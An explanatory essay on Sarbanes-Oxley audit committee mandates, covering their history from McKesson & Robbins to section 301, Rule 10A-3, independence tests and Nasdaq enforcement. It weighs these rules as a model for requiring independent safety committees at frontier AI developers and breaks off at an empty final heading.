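# Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee mandates as a template for statutory AI safety committees

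## What is an audit committee, and what would it mean to copy it for AI safety?

An audit committee is a group of company directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and the outside accountants who check it. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires nearly every company listed on a US stock exchange to have an audit committee made up only of directors who hold no management post and have no disqualifying tie to the company. A similar law for artificial intelligence would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to have a safety committee of independent directors, who would oversee the safety of those models and their release.

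### Who runs a company, and who checks its accounts

Shareholders own a public company, but managers run it day to day. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, sets senior executives' pay and weighs in on major decisions such as mergers. Boards divide their work among committees, such as a compensation committee for pay and an audit committee for dealing with the auditors. FINRA's *Get On Board*, a guide for investors from the body that oversees American stockbrokers, sorts directors by their distance from management. Inside directors are executives of the company. Outside directors are not employees, but they may still have a material tie to the company, for example as the chief executive's brother or as a supplier who does a lot of business with it. Independent directors are outside directors with no such tie.

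Managers also write the company's financial statements. An outside accounting firm, called the external auditor, then examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly follow accepted accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, describes this work in *All About Auditors* (2002). The auditor studies the company's internal controls (the procedures by which a company prevents and detects errors and fraud), inspects the books, asks questions and seeks confirmations. An auditor who cannot conclude that the statements are fair must either make the company change them or decline to issue the standard report.

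A clean audit opinion gives less assurance than many readers suppose. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the current standard from the board that regulates auditors of public companies, the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. An older PCAOB standard, *AS 1001*, gave much of the reason: managers know the company's transactions directly, while the auditor learns about them only through the audit.

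An audit committee is made up of part-time directors who question the people who prepared the accounts and the people who checked them. It does not repeat the audit. The Act defines the committee by that purpose. If a company sets up no audit committee, its whole board counts as one and every director must pass the independence test, so a company whose chief executive sits on the board would fail.

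### The problem of the self-written report

Investors judge managers largely by a report that the managers write. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that put the Act's committee requirements into effect, explains that this is a hazard because markets press managers for good short-term results, and pay that rises with the share price can add to the pressure. The external auditor ought to be the remedy, but an auditor who sees management as the employer, with the power to hire, fire and pay, may have little incentive to raise concerns.

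Before 2002, many companies had dealt with this on paper but not in practice. Stock exchanges had adopted audit committee requirements from the 1970s on, and the committee often had the formal power to choose the auditor. *Senate Report 107-205*, which accompanied the bill, reproduces a letter from John Biggs, the chairman of the pension fund TIAA-CREF. Biggs wrote that the committee was "formally responsible for hiring and firing the outside auditor" while management controlled nearly all the other work the audit firm might do for the company.

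Non-audit work had become the larger business for accounting firms. Between 1988 and 1999, management consulting rose from 22 to 50 percent of the average revenue of the five biggest firms, while accounting and auditing fell from 55 to 31 percent. By the time of the Senate report, accounting firms collected an average of $2.69 in non-audit fees for every dollar of audit fees. A finance chief who could not dismiss the auditor could still cancel the consulting contract. The report presents these figures alongside a rise in restatements (corrected versions of accounts already published), from an average of 49 a year between 1990 and 1997 to 150 a year in 1999 and 2000. The timing is consistent with the view that consulting fees weakened audits, but a stricter regulator would also have produced more restatements, so the figures don't establish the cause.

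Calder Pumps, an invented company, has real sales of $96 million this year, but investors expect $100 million. In the last week of December, the finance chief tells the staff to record $4 million of orders that customers will not receive until February. Calder now reports $100 million, which keeps up the share price and the bonuses that depend on it. If real sales are $96 million again next year, only $92 million of them are left to report, so Calder has to record $8 million from the following year to reach $100 million. The year after that, it has to record $12 million early. The finance chief has to move more sales forward each year or admit what happened.

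The warehouse supervisor would notice on the first day, because pumps that Calder has booked as sold are still on the floor. But the supervisor's boss answers to the finance chief, so a complaint sent up that line would reach the person it is about. Most people in the supervisor's position would keep quiet or decide that accounting is somebody else's job.

The external auditor comes in January, matches a sample of December invoices against the shipping papers, and finds one sale of $600,000 that left the warehouse too late. The finance chief explains that the customer asked Calder to store the pumps. This is sometimes true, and under certain conditions such a sale counts. A stubborn auditor would ask for the customer's letter and widen the sample. But the partner in charge knows that Calder pays the firm $1 million for the audit and, if it is an average client, another $2.69 million for advice,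 and that the finance chief has a say over both. The sale can get through the audit without a bribe if the partner gives a good client the benefit of the doubt.

After that, discovery is very unlikely for a while. The directors see the finance chief's slides and a clean audit opinion. The shareholders see a company that met its target, and they learn otherwise only when the shortfall has grown too large to make up and Calder publishes a restatement.

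If Calder had an audit committee with the powers that the 2002 Act requires, the supervisor could write anonymously to directors who do not work for the finance chief. The auditor could take the $600,000 invoice to the same directors, who approve the audit fee, can replace the firm and must resolve its disagreements with management. If the explanation seemed weak, they could hire their own accountants at Calder's expense. The finance chief might still convince them, but would have to persuade people whose positions do not depend on this year's sales figure.

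The arrangement can fail at each of these points. The supervisor may not write, the sample may miss the invoice, and the directors may not ask a second question. The SEC conceded that a committee "must place some reliance on management" for its information, and gave this as the reason for the complaints channel.

### The parallel claim for AI

A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, is in a position much like the finance chief's. Its staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting computer security flaws or giving instructions for a biological weapon. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, writes the public report on the tests and chooses the release date, while rivals are releasing their own models. An engineer who knows that a test planned for two weeks ran for two days is in a position like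 that of Calder's warehouse supervisor.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, argues that the AI industry shares four conditions with corporate accounting before the Act: outsiders know less than insiders, incentives encourage the wrong behavior, companies report on themselves, and no rule requires outside verification. It proposes borrowing personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls from the Act.

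The first three conditions fit well enough, but the fourth does not describe accounting in 2001. Federal law had required independent audits of public companies for decades, and investors had plenty of audit opinions to read. The problem was the relationship between auditors and managers. On audit requirements, the AI industry looks more like American business before the securities laws of the 1930s, when no federal statute required an audit. This difference matters for anyone copying the audit committee, because the 2002 mandate was meant to repair a system that already had trained auditors, a legal duty to be audited and detailed accounting rules.

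Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already commissioned METR, an outside research organisation, to evaluate some of their models. Schuett therefore counts METR as an external auditor, although METR does not see itself as one. A developer that commissions its own evaluator is in roughly the same position as Calder's finance chief was with the audit firm. The evaluator also has less to check against than a financial auditor does. In Schuett's account, an audit compares something with criteria fixed in advance, as a financial auditor compares a company's statements with an accounting standard, but the risks of frontier models are inherently hard to assess.

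Schuett proposes an internal audit function, a team inside the company but separate from senior management. It would examine how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. The team could give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk and give whistleblowers someone to go to. Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture the team, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. Both concerns apply equally to a committee of directors.

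At least one case of pressure to ship appears to be documented. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. According to the same report, staff concerns about security went unheeded months before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach. One newspaper's reading of one company's emails can't show how common this pattern is, but an audit committee's complaints channel exists to carry this kind of warning past the executives.

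The comparison is weak in two other ways. First, audit committees protect shareholders, and directors have a legal duty to put shareholders' interests ahead of their own. Most of the people whom a dangerous model might hurt own no shares in its developer, and shareholders may well prefer an early release. Second, an audit committee that learns the truth a year late can still do something useful, but an AI safety committee may be able to do very little by then. Calder can correct its accounts, at some cost and embarrassment, but Schuett points out that frontier models can spread rapidly and that it is difficult to stop a deployed model from causing harm.

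### The template as a list of parts

Arguments about copying the audit committee get confused when people have different features in mind, such as independent directors or the threat of losing a stock exchange listing. It helps to treat the template as a list of features that a legislature could adopt or reject individually.

| Feature | In financial reporting | For a safety committee |
|---|---|---|
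| Independence | Members take no pay from the company beyond their fees as directors | The same, perhaps with limits on ties to investors and suppliers |
| Power over the auditor | The committee hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor, who reports to it | The committee chooses the outside evaluators and settles what they may examine |
| Advisers and budget | The committee can hire its own lawyers and accountants, and the company must pay | The committee can hire security and machine-learning specialists, and pay for computing time |
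| Complaints channel | Employees can report doubtful accounting anonymously | Employees can report skipped tests or buried results |
| Expertise | The company discloses whether a financial expert sits on the committee | Someone on the committee can read a model evaluation critically |
| Disclosure | Investors learn who the members are and which exemptions the company uses | The public learns who the members are, and possibly what they advised |
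| Sanction | Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that does not comply | A fine or a bar on release, since an unlisted company has no listing to lose |

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have accepted a voluntary version of parts of this list. They have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

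The features are separable in theory, but some of them do little alone. The SEC argued that if management decides whether to pay the committee's advisers, both the committee and the advisers may become less willing to take up a disagreement with management, and the right to hire advisers loses much of its value. Expertise and the complaints channel probably depend on each other in a similar way, since an anonymous note about a flawed evaluation is of little use to directors who cannot tell whether the flaw is serious. So if a study finds a benefit from independent directors at companies that also had a funded committee and a regulated auditor, a legislator may not learn much from it about the effect of independence alone.

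The Act's standards let the audit committee choose the auditor, hear complaints and pay for advice, but they don't let it stop managers from publishing the accounts. A safety committee that could block the release of a model would therefore have a power that isn't in the audit committee template, and the argument for that power would have to be based on something other than the record of Sarbanes-Oxley.

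## How did a voluntary practice become federal law?

The audit committee requirement of 2002 followed more than sixty years of recommendations. Most came after a scandal, and companies and stock exchanges usually adopted only part of what reformers wanted.

### McKesson and Robbins

The drug company McKesson & Robbins reported total assets of $87 million in its 1937 accounts, but about $20 million of that was inventory and customer debts that did not exist. *Audit Committees* (Loomis, 1978), a speech by an SEC commissioner, says that the accounts also included $18 million of fictitious sales and that top managers had kept the fraud going for about ten years. The man in charge was Philip Musica, a twice-convicted felon who had taken over the company under a false name. His brothers produced the paperwork for the fraud.

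An outside firm had audited the accounts. Its auditors testified that they had seen an agency contract, a guarantee from a parent company supposedly in Liverpool, and a credit report that made the parent look sound. By March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939) thought these documents were forged or had no real backing.

McKesson's directors claimed that management, not the board, had arranged the audit (Kirkland & Ellis, *Outside Perspectives*, 2003). In December 1940 the SEC recommended that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and arrange the details of the engagement. The New York Stock Exchange had already called a similar committee desirable "where practicable" (Birkett, *The Recent History of Corporate Audit Committees*, 1986). Such a committee might not have caught Musica, because an auditor it chose could have received the same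 forgeries. But the SEC had the narrower aim of making auditors less dependent on the managers whose work they checked.

Neither recommendation was binding, and few companies followed them. General Motors had an audit committee from 1939, but a business survey that Loomis cites found that only 24 percent of companies had one in 1967, 27 years after the SEC's recommendation.

### Bribes and the first listing rule

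The SEC tried again in 1972, after the Penn Central railroad collapsed, and endorsed audit committees of outside directors for all publicly held companies. From 1974 it required companies to tell shareholders who sat on the audit committee or to state that they had none, so a company could still comply without having one.

The next push came in the mid-1970s, when the SEC discovered that Lockheed and other companies had been paying off foreign officials and making illegal campaign contributions. It eventually investigated about 400 companies, according to the magazine CFO. The companies had hidden the payments in false records, so the scandal was also an accounting problem.

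On 5 May 1976 three senators introduced a bill that would have required audit committees of outside directors. Six days later Hills (1976), the SEC's chairman, wrote to the head of the NYSE, suggesting that the exchange could get the same result by changing its listing policies, "without increasing direct government regulation". Hills reported that some of the companies in the SEC's bribery cases had no audit committee. At all but one of the others, the committee had existed for only part of the period or had not been wholly independent of management. The Senate took no action on the bill.

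Hills also thought that perhaps two-thirds of NYSE companies already had independent committees. The exchange's own count was lower. For *Independent Audit Committees* (1976), NYSE staff telephoned executives at 150 listed companies and found that 81 (54 percent) had a committee that met the exchange's definition, with at least three outside directors. Another 35 had some other kind of audit committee, bringing the share with any committee to 77 percent, and 34 had none. Larger companies were more likely to meet the definition. Of the 50 sampled from those with the most shareholders, 34 did, compared with 20 of the 50 sampled from those with the fewest.

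The NYSE adopted its audit committee rule in January 1977, the SEC approved it in March, and companies had until 30 June 1978 to comply. The rule covered about 1,500 domestic companies with common stock on the exchange, which could delist a company that failed to maintain a qualified committee. Foreign companies and companies listed elsewhere were exempt.

The rule also had large gaps. The text in NYSE's *Proposed Rule Change* (1977) required members to be free of any relationship that would interfere with their independent judgment "in the opinion of" the company's own board. A former officer drawing a company pension could serve if the board approved, as long as former officers were a minority of the committee. So could a director from the company's bank or one of its suppliers. The exchange's stricter first draft did not count former officers, consultants or the company's outside lawyers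 as outside directors, although it also left some cases to the board's opinion of a person's judgment. More than 25 of the roughly 70 comment letters discussed how to treat directors with business ties to the company, and the exchange left most of the hard cases to boards. It also declined to specify the committee's duties.

An SEC investigation published in January 1978 suggests that this last omission mattered. National Telephone was running short of cash while it reported high earnings and projected growth. It had an audit committee of three outside directors, but the committee never met.

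Between 1967 and 1977, the share of surveyed companies with an audit committee rose from 24 to 90 percent. Most of that growth came before any exchange rule took effect, but it was not entirely voluntary. The SEC had been imposing committees on individual companies when it settled cases against them, and in the later years managers could see a listing rule coming.

### The Treadway Commission asks for a federal rule

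After a run of business failures in the early 1980s, five accounting organizations sponsored a private inquiry, led by former SEC commissioner James Treadway, into fraudulent financial reporting. The Treadway Commission (1987) asked the SEC to require every public company to have an audit committee composed solely of independent directors. Only the NYSE required this at the time. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq market, had recently begun to require audit committees at its larger companies, but only a majority of members had to be independent.

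The inquiry had some evidence for its proposal. About 85 percent of public companies had audit committees, compared with 69 percent of the companies in fraud cases that the SEC brought between 1981 and 1986. The 69 percent figure was probably too high, because the researchers left out 39 of the 119 cases. In those 39, a committee was unlikely, but the researchers could not check. If none of those companies had a committee, the share falls to about 46 percent.

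I don't think this comparison is strong evidence. None of the 39 companies was listed on the NYSE, and many were selling shares to the public for the first time, so companies like these were less likely to have committees anyway. More than two-thirds of the companies the Treadway Commission could check had a committee and still ended up in a fraud case, so the Commission recognized that "the mere existence of an audit committee is not enough." It recommended that committees have written charters, adequate resources and standing authority to hire outside lawyers and experts. Separately, it wanted companies to have an internal complaints procedure that protected employees from reprisal.

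The SEC's commissioners unanimously rejected the proposed rule. In December 1988 the agency instead wrote to the NASD and every exchange except the NYSE, urging them to consider raising their standards. Ruder, the SEC's chairman, explained the decision in *Concerning the Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1988). The agency could make rules directly, but Ruder thought the exchanges were better placed to consider the difficulties of smaller companies and to grant exemptions.

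Two commissioners thought that even the letters went too far, for reasons set out in *The Treadway Commission Report* (Grundfest and Berueffy, 1989). Commissioner Cox thought corporate governance was a matter for the states and did not want the SEC to regulate it through a "back-door". Commissioner Grundfest preferred heavier penalties for fraudulent reports, which would give companies a reason to prevent fraud and leave them free to choose the cheapest way to do so. His argument is serious, but it depends on the authorities catching enough fraud for the penalties to deter it.

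GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended in *CPA Audit Quality* (1989) that the SEC reverse its decision. The SEC did not, but in 1991 Congress required larger banks to have independent audit committees.

Hills acknowledged in 1976 that a burdensome listing rule can make an exchange less attractive to companies. When the matter is left to the exchanges, one that sets a strict standard on its own may lose business to one that doesn't.

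### The Blue Ribbon Committee

By 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, was worried about "earnings management", bending accounting judgments to reach a profit target. In response, the NYSE and the NASD set up the Blue Ribbon Committee, an eleven-member panel of regulators, accountants and executives. It published ten recommendations in February 1999, according to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999).

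The exchanges moved quickly this time, and in December 1999 the SEC approved their new listing rules. According to the SEC's *Fact Sheet*, the rules generally required a committee to have at least three members, all of them independent and able to read financial statements. The rules also made the definition of independence stricter.

A Nasdaq company's board could make an exception for one director who failed the independence test, according to FindLaw's *Memorandum* (2000). Nasdaq companies had 18 months to comply with the new membership requirements, and existing committee members at NYSE companies could stay until they stood for re-election, according to FindLaw's *The New Audit Committee Rules*. The SEC's new rules covered disclosure and the review of quarterly accounts, but still did not require a company to have an audit committee.

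### Enron, WorldCom and Congress

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. It was listed on the NYSE and had the audit committee that the exchange required, so the lack of one could not explain the failure. In February 2002 the SEC asked the NYSE and the NASD to review their governance standards again.

Congress was working on its own response, and the House passed a fairly mild bill on 24 April by 334 votes to 90. A tougher Senate bill cleared the Banking Committee on 18 June by 17 votes to 4, but its prospects on the floor were uncertain. A week later the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had treated $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made its profits look far larger than they were.

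The Senate passed its bill on 15 July by 97 votes to 0. The final text closely followed the Senate version, and on 25 July it passed the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. President Bush signed it on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Critics have called the process hasty. The House votes in April and July were on different bills, so they don't measure WorldCom's effect exactly, but the much greater support for the stricter bill suggests that WorldCom had an effect.

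According to vLex's *Proposed New Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, the NYSE had already published proposals for majority-independent boards and wholly independent audit committees, and it expected to take final action on 1 August. That was two days after the President signed the Act.

### What section 301 added

Section 301 of the Act covers audit committees. Most of its provisions had a precedent in an exchange rule or an earlier recommendation.

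| Feature | Before the Act | Under section 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exchanges set their own rules and exceptions | Every exchange must refuse to list a company that does not comply |
| Independence | Exchange tests, with some exceptions left to the board | No pay beyond directors' fees and no affiliation with the company |
| Choice of auditor | The committee shared authority with the full board | The committee is directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor |
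| Complaints | The Treadway Commission recommended an internal procedure | The committee must have a procedure that allows anonymous reports from employees |
| Advisers and money | The Treadway Commission recommended both | The committee can hire advisers, and the company must pay |

The SEC explained that the federal independence test leaves out some commercial relationships, such as ordinary bank lending, and that the agency relies on the exchanges to restrict other ties. However, under the rule the SEC proposed in January 2003, the exchanges would lose much of their discretion because they could no longer excuse particular relationships case by case, as FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* points out.

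The audit committee, the principle of independence and even the threat of delisting existed before the law. The law set a minimum that no exchange could undercut, and it gave the committee powers that had previously depended on the rest of the board. Some of this would probably have happened anyway at NYSE companies, given the exchange's 2002 proposals. It is hard to say how much, because the exchange drew them up at the SEC's request while Congress was considering its own law.

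Congress had much more practice to build on in 2002 than legislators would have if they mandated AI safety committees now. The NYSE had required audit committees for 24 years, and Congress could see which parts of the arrangement companies had been able to evade. The six AI companies with voluntary commitments have so far agreed only to aim for a first committee meeting. A statute passed now would change much more than section 301 did, and legislators would know much less about what such a committee should do. Waiting for the practice to mature would give them more to copy, but companies were very slow to adopt audit committees voluntarily until regulators began to press them.

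## What does the law require, and how is it enforced?

Congress imposed the audit committee duty on companies indirectly, through Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which directed the SEC to write a rule. Rule 10A-3, which dates from April 2003, requires the stock exchanges to refuse a listing to any company whose audit committee does not meet five requirements. These cover the members' independence, the committee's authority over the external auditor, complaints, advisers and funding. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*.

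The rule applies to listed companies of every size, including those with only bonds on an exchange. The SEC refused to exempt small companies, partly because they commit fraud too. The rule doesn't cover unlisted companies, even those that must file public reports with the SEC. Foreign companies with statutory auditors, such as those in Japan, have a separate accommodation. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* points out that a company in which one holder has most of the votes is exempt from some of the NYSE's other board requirements but still needs an independent audit committee.

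### Who counts as independent

Under the federal test, a committee member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. Nor may a member be an "affiliated person", meaning someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control as the company.

The bar on fees applies to any amount. Several companies and their advisers asked for an exception for trivial sums, but the SEC refused because the Act prohibits "any" such fee. Congress had included an exception for small amounts in another part of the Act but not in this one. The SEC also thought that a company paying a trivial fee could easily find another supplier.

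Indirect payments also count. A member fails the test if the company pays a fee to the member's spouse, minor child, or child living at home. A member also fails if they are a partner or executive officer of a firm that sells the company accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services.

The bar on affiliates is harder to apply, because control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. To spare most people that inquiry, the SEC added a safe harbor under which a person does not count as controlling a company if they are not an executive officer of it and own no more than 10 percent of any class of its voting shares. Some commenters worried that 10 percent would become a ceiling in practice, so the SEC added a paragraph to prevent that reading. Above 10 percent, there is no presumption either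 way, and whether a person controls the company depends on the facts.

### Three candidates for one seat

Suppose that Calder Pumps, the invented company with the early sales, is listed on the NYSE and has three candidates for its audit committee.

Calder pays one of them, an engineering professor, $5,000 a year for advice on pump seals. The professor fails the federal test, however small the fee is next to a professor's salary, but could pass it the day after the contract ended because the test covers only current relationships. A research grant from Calder to the professor's university would probably not count as an indirect payment. The rule's examples concern firms in which the member is a partner or executive, and a professor is usually neither. This gap would matter more for a safety committee, since an AI company might look for directors in the university departments it funds.

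Another candidate is a general partner in an investment fund that holds 15 percent of Calder's voting shares. The fund is too large for the safe harbor, so Calder has to work out whether the fund controls it. If no other shareholder has more than 3 percent and the fund effectively picks the chief executive, the fund probably does. That makes the fund an affiliate, and the partner fails because an affiliate's general partners automatically count as affiliates. If Calder's founding family holds 45 percent and regularly outvotes the fund, the partner may well pass the control test. Even then, the partner would fail if the fund charged Calder for financial advice.

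The third candidate ran Calder's finance department until last year and now draws a fixed pension. The federal test allows this because a fixed pension is not a prohibited fee as long as it does not depend on further work, and the SEC did not include a "look back" period for former employees. Under the federal rule alone, a former finance chief could help oversee accounts they had recently prepared. The SEC expected the exchanges to close this gap. According to Perkins Coie, the NYSE treats anyone who was an employee within the past three years as not independent, so this candidate would have to wait about two more years.

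Foreign companies, unlike American ones, can also seat some of their own employees on the audit committee. German law, for example, puts employees on supervisory boards, and the rule lets them serve on the committee if they are not executive officers. The SEC reasoned that they can provide "an independent check on management".

### Power over the auditor

The audit committee is directly responsible for hiring, paying, overseeing and dismissing the auditor, and for settling the auditor's disagreements with management. Shareholders can still vote on the choice of auditor if the company's rules provide for it, but any recommendation to them must come from the committee.

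The federal rule does not extend this authority to internal auditors, the employees who check the company's procedures. The SEC asked for views on adding them but dropped the idea after most commenters who addressed it were opposed. A law that copied only Rule 10A-3 would therefore leave out the internal audit team that Schuett recommends for AI developers.

Section 202 of the Act addresses the consulting fees that made auditors reluctant to upset management. It requires the audit committee to approve in advance the audit and any other service the auditor is allowed to sell to the company. Another section bans some services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems.

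The exception for small amounts covers non-audit services worth up to 5 percent of what the company pays the auditor in that year. It applies only if the company did not recognize them as non-audit services when it hired the firm and the committee approves them before the audit ends. If Calder paid its auditor $2 million in a year, the exception would cover at most $100,000.

Advance approval gives the committee a veto, which does not completely solve Calder's problem. The committee can stop the finance chief from rewarding an agreeable auditor with a new consulting contract, but it has no obvious way to make the finance chief buy advice from an auditor who has been difficult. The ban on some services helps by reducing the business that management can take away.

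### Complaints, advisers and money

The complaints procedure must cover accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Anyone can complain, but the requirement for a confidential, anonymous channel applies only to employees. The SEC left the design to each committee, reasoning that a procedure suited to a small company would not suit a multinational. Most supporters of detailed federal requirements were consultants and other firms that sell complaint systems, though several investor representatives also supported such requirements.

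Two of these limits would cause problems at an AI company. An engineer who reports that managers skipped a safety test is not raising an accounting concern, so a safety mandate would need to define which concerns it covers. People who know about a bad test may work for an outside evaluator such as METR rather than for the AI company. The SEC noticed a similar problem with investment funds, which rarely have employees because other firms do most of their work. It encouraged the exchanges to consider whom the complaint channel should cover.

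The committee can hire whatever advisers it considers necessary, and it decides how much money the company must provide to pay them and the auditor. The SEC asked whether to limit the committee's spending, and nearly all of those who answered said no, arguing that the members' own legal duties and the rest of the board would prevent abuse. The final rule sets no limit. It also requires the company to fund the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, which the SEC added after commenters pointed out that the draft covered only advisers.

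### Expertise and the exchanges' additions

Section 407 of the Act requires a company to tell investors whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. Neither section 407 nor Rule 10A-3 requires any committee member to understand accounting. The SEC defines a financial expert as someone who understands accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and the work of an audit committee. The expert must have gained that knowledge through relevant experience, such as preparing or auditing accounts or supervising people who do.

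The exchanges are stricter. The NYSE kept its 1999 requirement of three financially literate members, according to CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized*, and Nasdaq (2024) also sets a minimum of three. Both exchanges require at least one member with a background in finance or accounting, so in practice a listed company can't just explain why it has no financial expert, as section 407 permits. A company on the NYSE must also make a disclosure if a member serves on the audit committees of more than three public companies. Serving on that many is a reasonable warning sign, because the job is part-time and involves reading a lot of documents.

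Several commenters wanted the SEC to write the whole independence test, but a larger group preferred to leave additional criteria to the exchanges. The exchanges' rules also cover past employment and a wider range of relatives.

### From Congress to the company

Companies had up to three years after the President signed the Act to comply with its audit committee requirements. The exchanges had until 15 July 2003 to send the SEC their draft rules, and the SEC approved the NYSE's on 4 November (NYSE (2003)). Most companies then had to comply by their first annual shareholders' meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Foreign companies and the smallest domestic ones had until 31 July 2005.

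Much of this delay was for practical reasons. Companies needed time to find qualified directors, and shareholders elect directors at annual meetings, so an earlier deadline would have forced many companies to call special meetings. Safety committees would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse because fewer people are qualified to serve on them. AI developers release new models every few months, so several generations would be released before a mandate on this timetable took effect.

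Once the rules took effect, enforcement depended heavily on companies reporting their own breaches. A listed company must promptly notify its exchange after an executive officer learns of any "material" breach of the federal requirements. The NYSE later proposed requiring chief executives to report any breach of the exchange's governance rules, material or not (SEC, 2009). The SEC decided against requiring all companies to confirm their compliance periodically, although two exchanges already had or planned such a requirement.

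An exchange can check some of this from company disclosures. Companies must name their audit committee members in their annual reports, and a company that uses certain exemptions must disclose that and assess whether doing so weakens the committee. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether the directors chose the auditor themselves or simply approved the finance chief's choice.

### How long a company can be out of compliance

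The rule gives newly public companies extra time to make their audit committees independent, because before a company first sells shares to the public, its board often consists mostly of managers and venture capital investors. The SEC had proposed to exempt one committee member for 90 days, but most commenters thought that was too strict, and the final rule is more generous. Companies also get time if a member later stops being independent for reasons outside the member's control. The SEC gives the example of a member who is a partner in a law firm and loses independence because the company buys one of the firm's clients.

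| Situation | Time allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| First listing | One independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and the whole committee within a year | The company was not already required to file reports with the SEC |
| A member loses independence for reasons outside the member's reasonable control | Until the next annual shareholders' meeting or one year, whichever comes first | The company notifies the exchange |
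| One vacancy on a Nasdaq company's committee | The same, but 180 days if the annual meeting comes within that time | No other member is relying on the period in the row above |
| Other breaches of Nasdaq's committee rules | Generally 45 days to submit a plan, and up to 180 days from the notice to comply | Nasdaq's staff accept the plan |

A newly listed company can also phase in its three-member committee over its first year. Nasdaq does not let the company use a cure period immediately after the phase-in unless it met the requirement during the phase-in and then fell out of compliance. Without this restriction, a company might go nearly two years with an incomplete committee.

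For most of its first year as a listed company, a business may have a committee on which a minority of members are not independent. The SEC accepted this because it did not want to discourage companies from going public, and because members who knew the company's history could be useful during the transition. These reasons make sense for an ordinary manufacturer but are less persuasive for a company that may release a dangerous AI model in the same year.

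### Deficiency notices and delisting

Nasdaq's *Failure to Meet Listing Standards* sets out what happens if a company breaks the rules and no automatic cure period applies. Suppose Calder has moved to Nasdaq and starts paying one of its audit committee members for consulting. Nothing outside the member's control caused this, so the member can't stay on under the grace period.

Nasdaq's staff send Calder a deficiency notice on Monday 1 June. Calder has four business days, until Friday, to announce publicly that it received the notice and explain what it did wrong. If it doesn't, Nasdaq halts trading in its shares. Calder also has until 16 July to submit a plan to regain compliance. If the staff accept the plan, they can give Calder until 28 November, 180 days after the notice, to comply.

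The simplest remedy is to take the consultant off the committee. The two remaining members would satisfy Rule 10A-3, which sets no minimum size, and Nasdaq allows time to fill a single vacancy. If Calder refuses and November passes, the staff must issue a delisting determination with a date on which trading in the shares will stop. Calder then has seven days to request a hearing, and a request puts the suspension on hold. At least two people from outside Nasdaq hear the case, and they can confirm the delisting or grant Calder another exception. Calder can appeal their decision to a Nasdaq council, and the exchange's board may also review the outcome.

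Nasdaq can decide that delisting would be inappropriate for most breaches of its governance rules and send the company a public reprimand instead. It cannot do this for breaches of the requirements that come from Rule 10A-3. A company that breaches those requirements must comply, obtain more time or lose its listing.

Delisting is a strange punishment because it also hurts the shareholders whom the audit committee is supposed to protect. Their shares become harder to sell, while the finance chief may keep the job. An exchange has good reason to be patient, both to avoid this harm and to keep earning listing fees. In ordinary cases, the public notice may do more to secure compliance, since it comes within days and embarrasses the directors without harming investors as much.

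Rule 10A-3 does not require exchanges to publish total citations or delistings for audit committee failures. Researchers could count them from the announcements that companies have to make, but a low number of delistings would still be hard to interpret. Companies may be taking the threat of delisting seriously, or exchanges may keep granting extensions. The severity of the sanction is therefore weak evidence of how strictly exchanges enforce the mandate.

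For AI developers, the larger difficulty is that the requirements and their enforcement both depend on a stock exchange listing. The exchanges write the detailed rules, check compliance and impose the penalty. A statute that covered unlisted companies would have to assign all three jobs to someone else.

### Certification and internal control reports

The audit committee requirement was one part of a much larger law, and the SEC put some of the other parts into effect faster. It issued its rule on executive certification in August 2002, within a month of the President's signature, and its rules on financial experts and auditor independence in January 2003.

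Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Section 404 requires management to report annually on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give its own opinion on those controls.

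These duties change what the audit committee receives. If Calder's finance chief has to assess the controls over December sales and sign the result, the directors have a specific document to question and the auditor can check it. Without that document, independent directors would depend much more on thinking of the right questions themselves.

### The auditors' regulator in 2026

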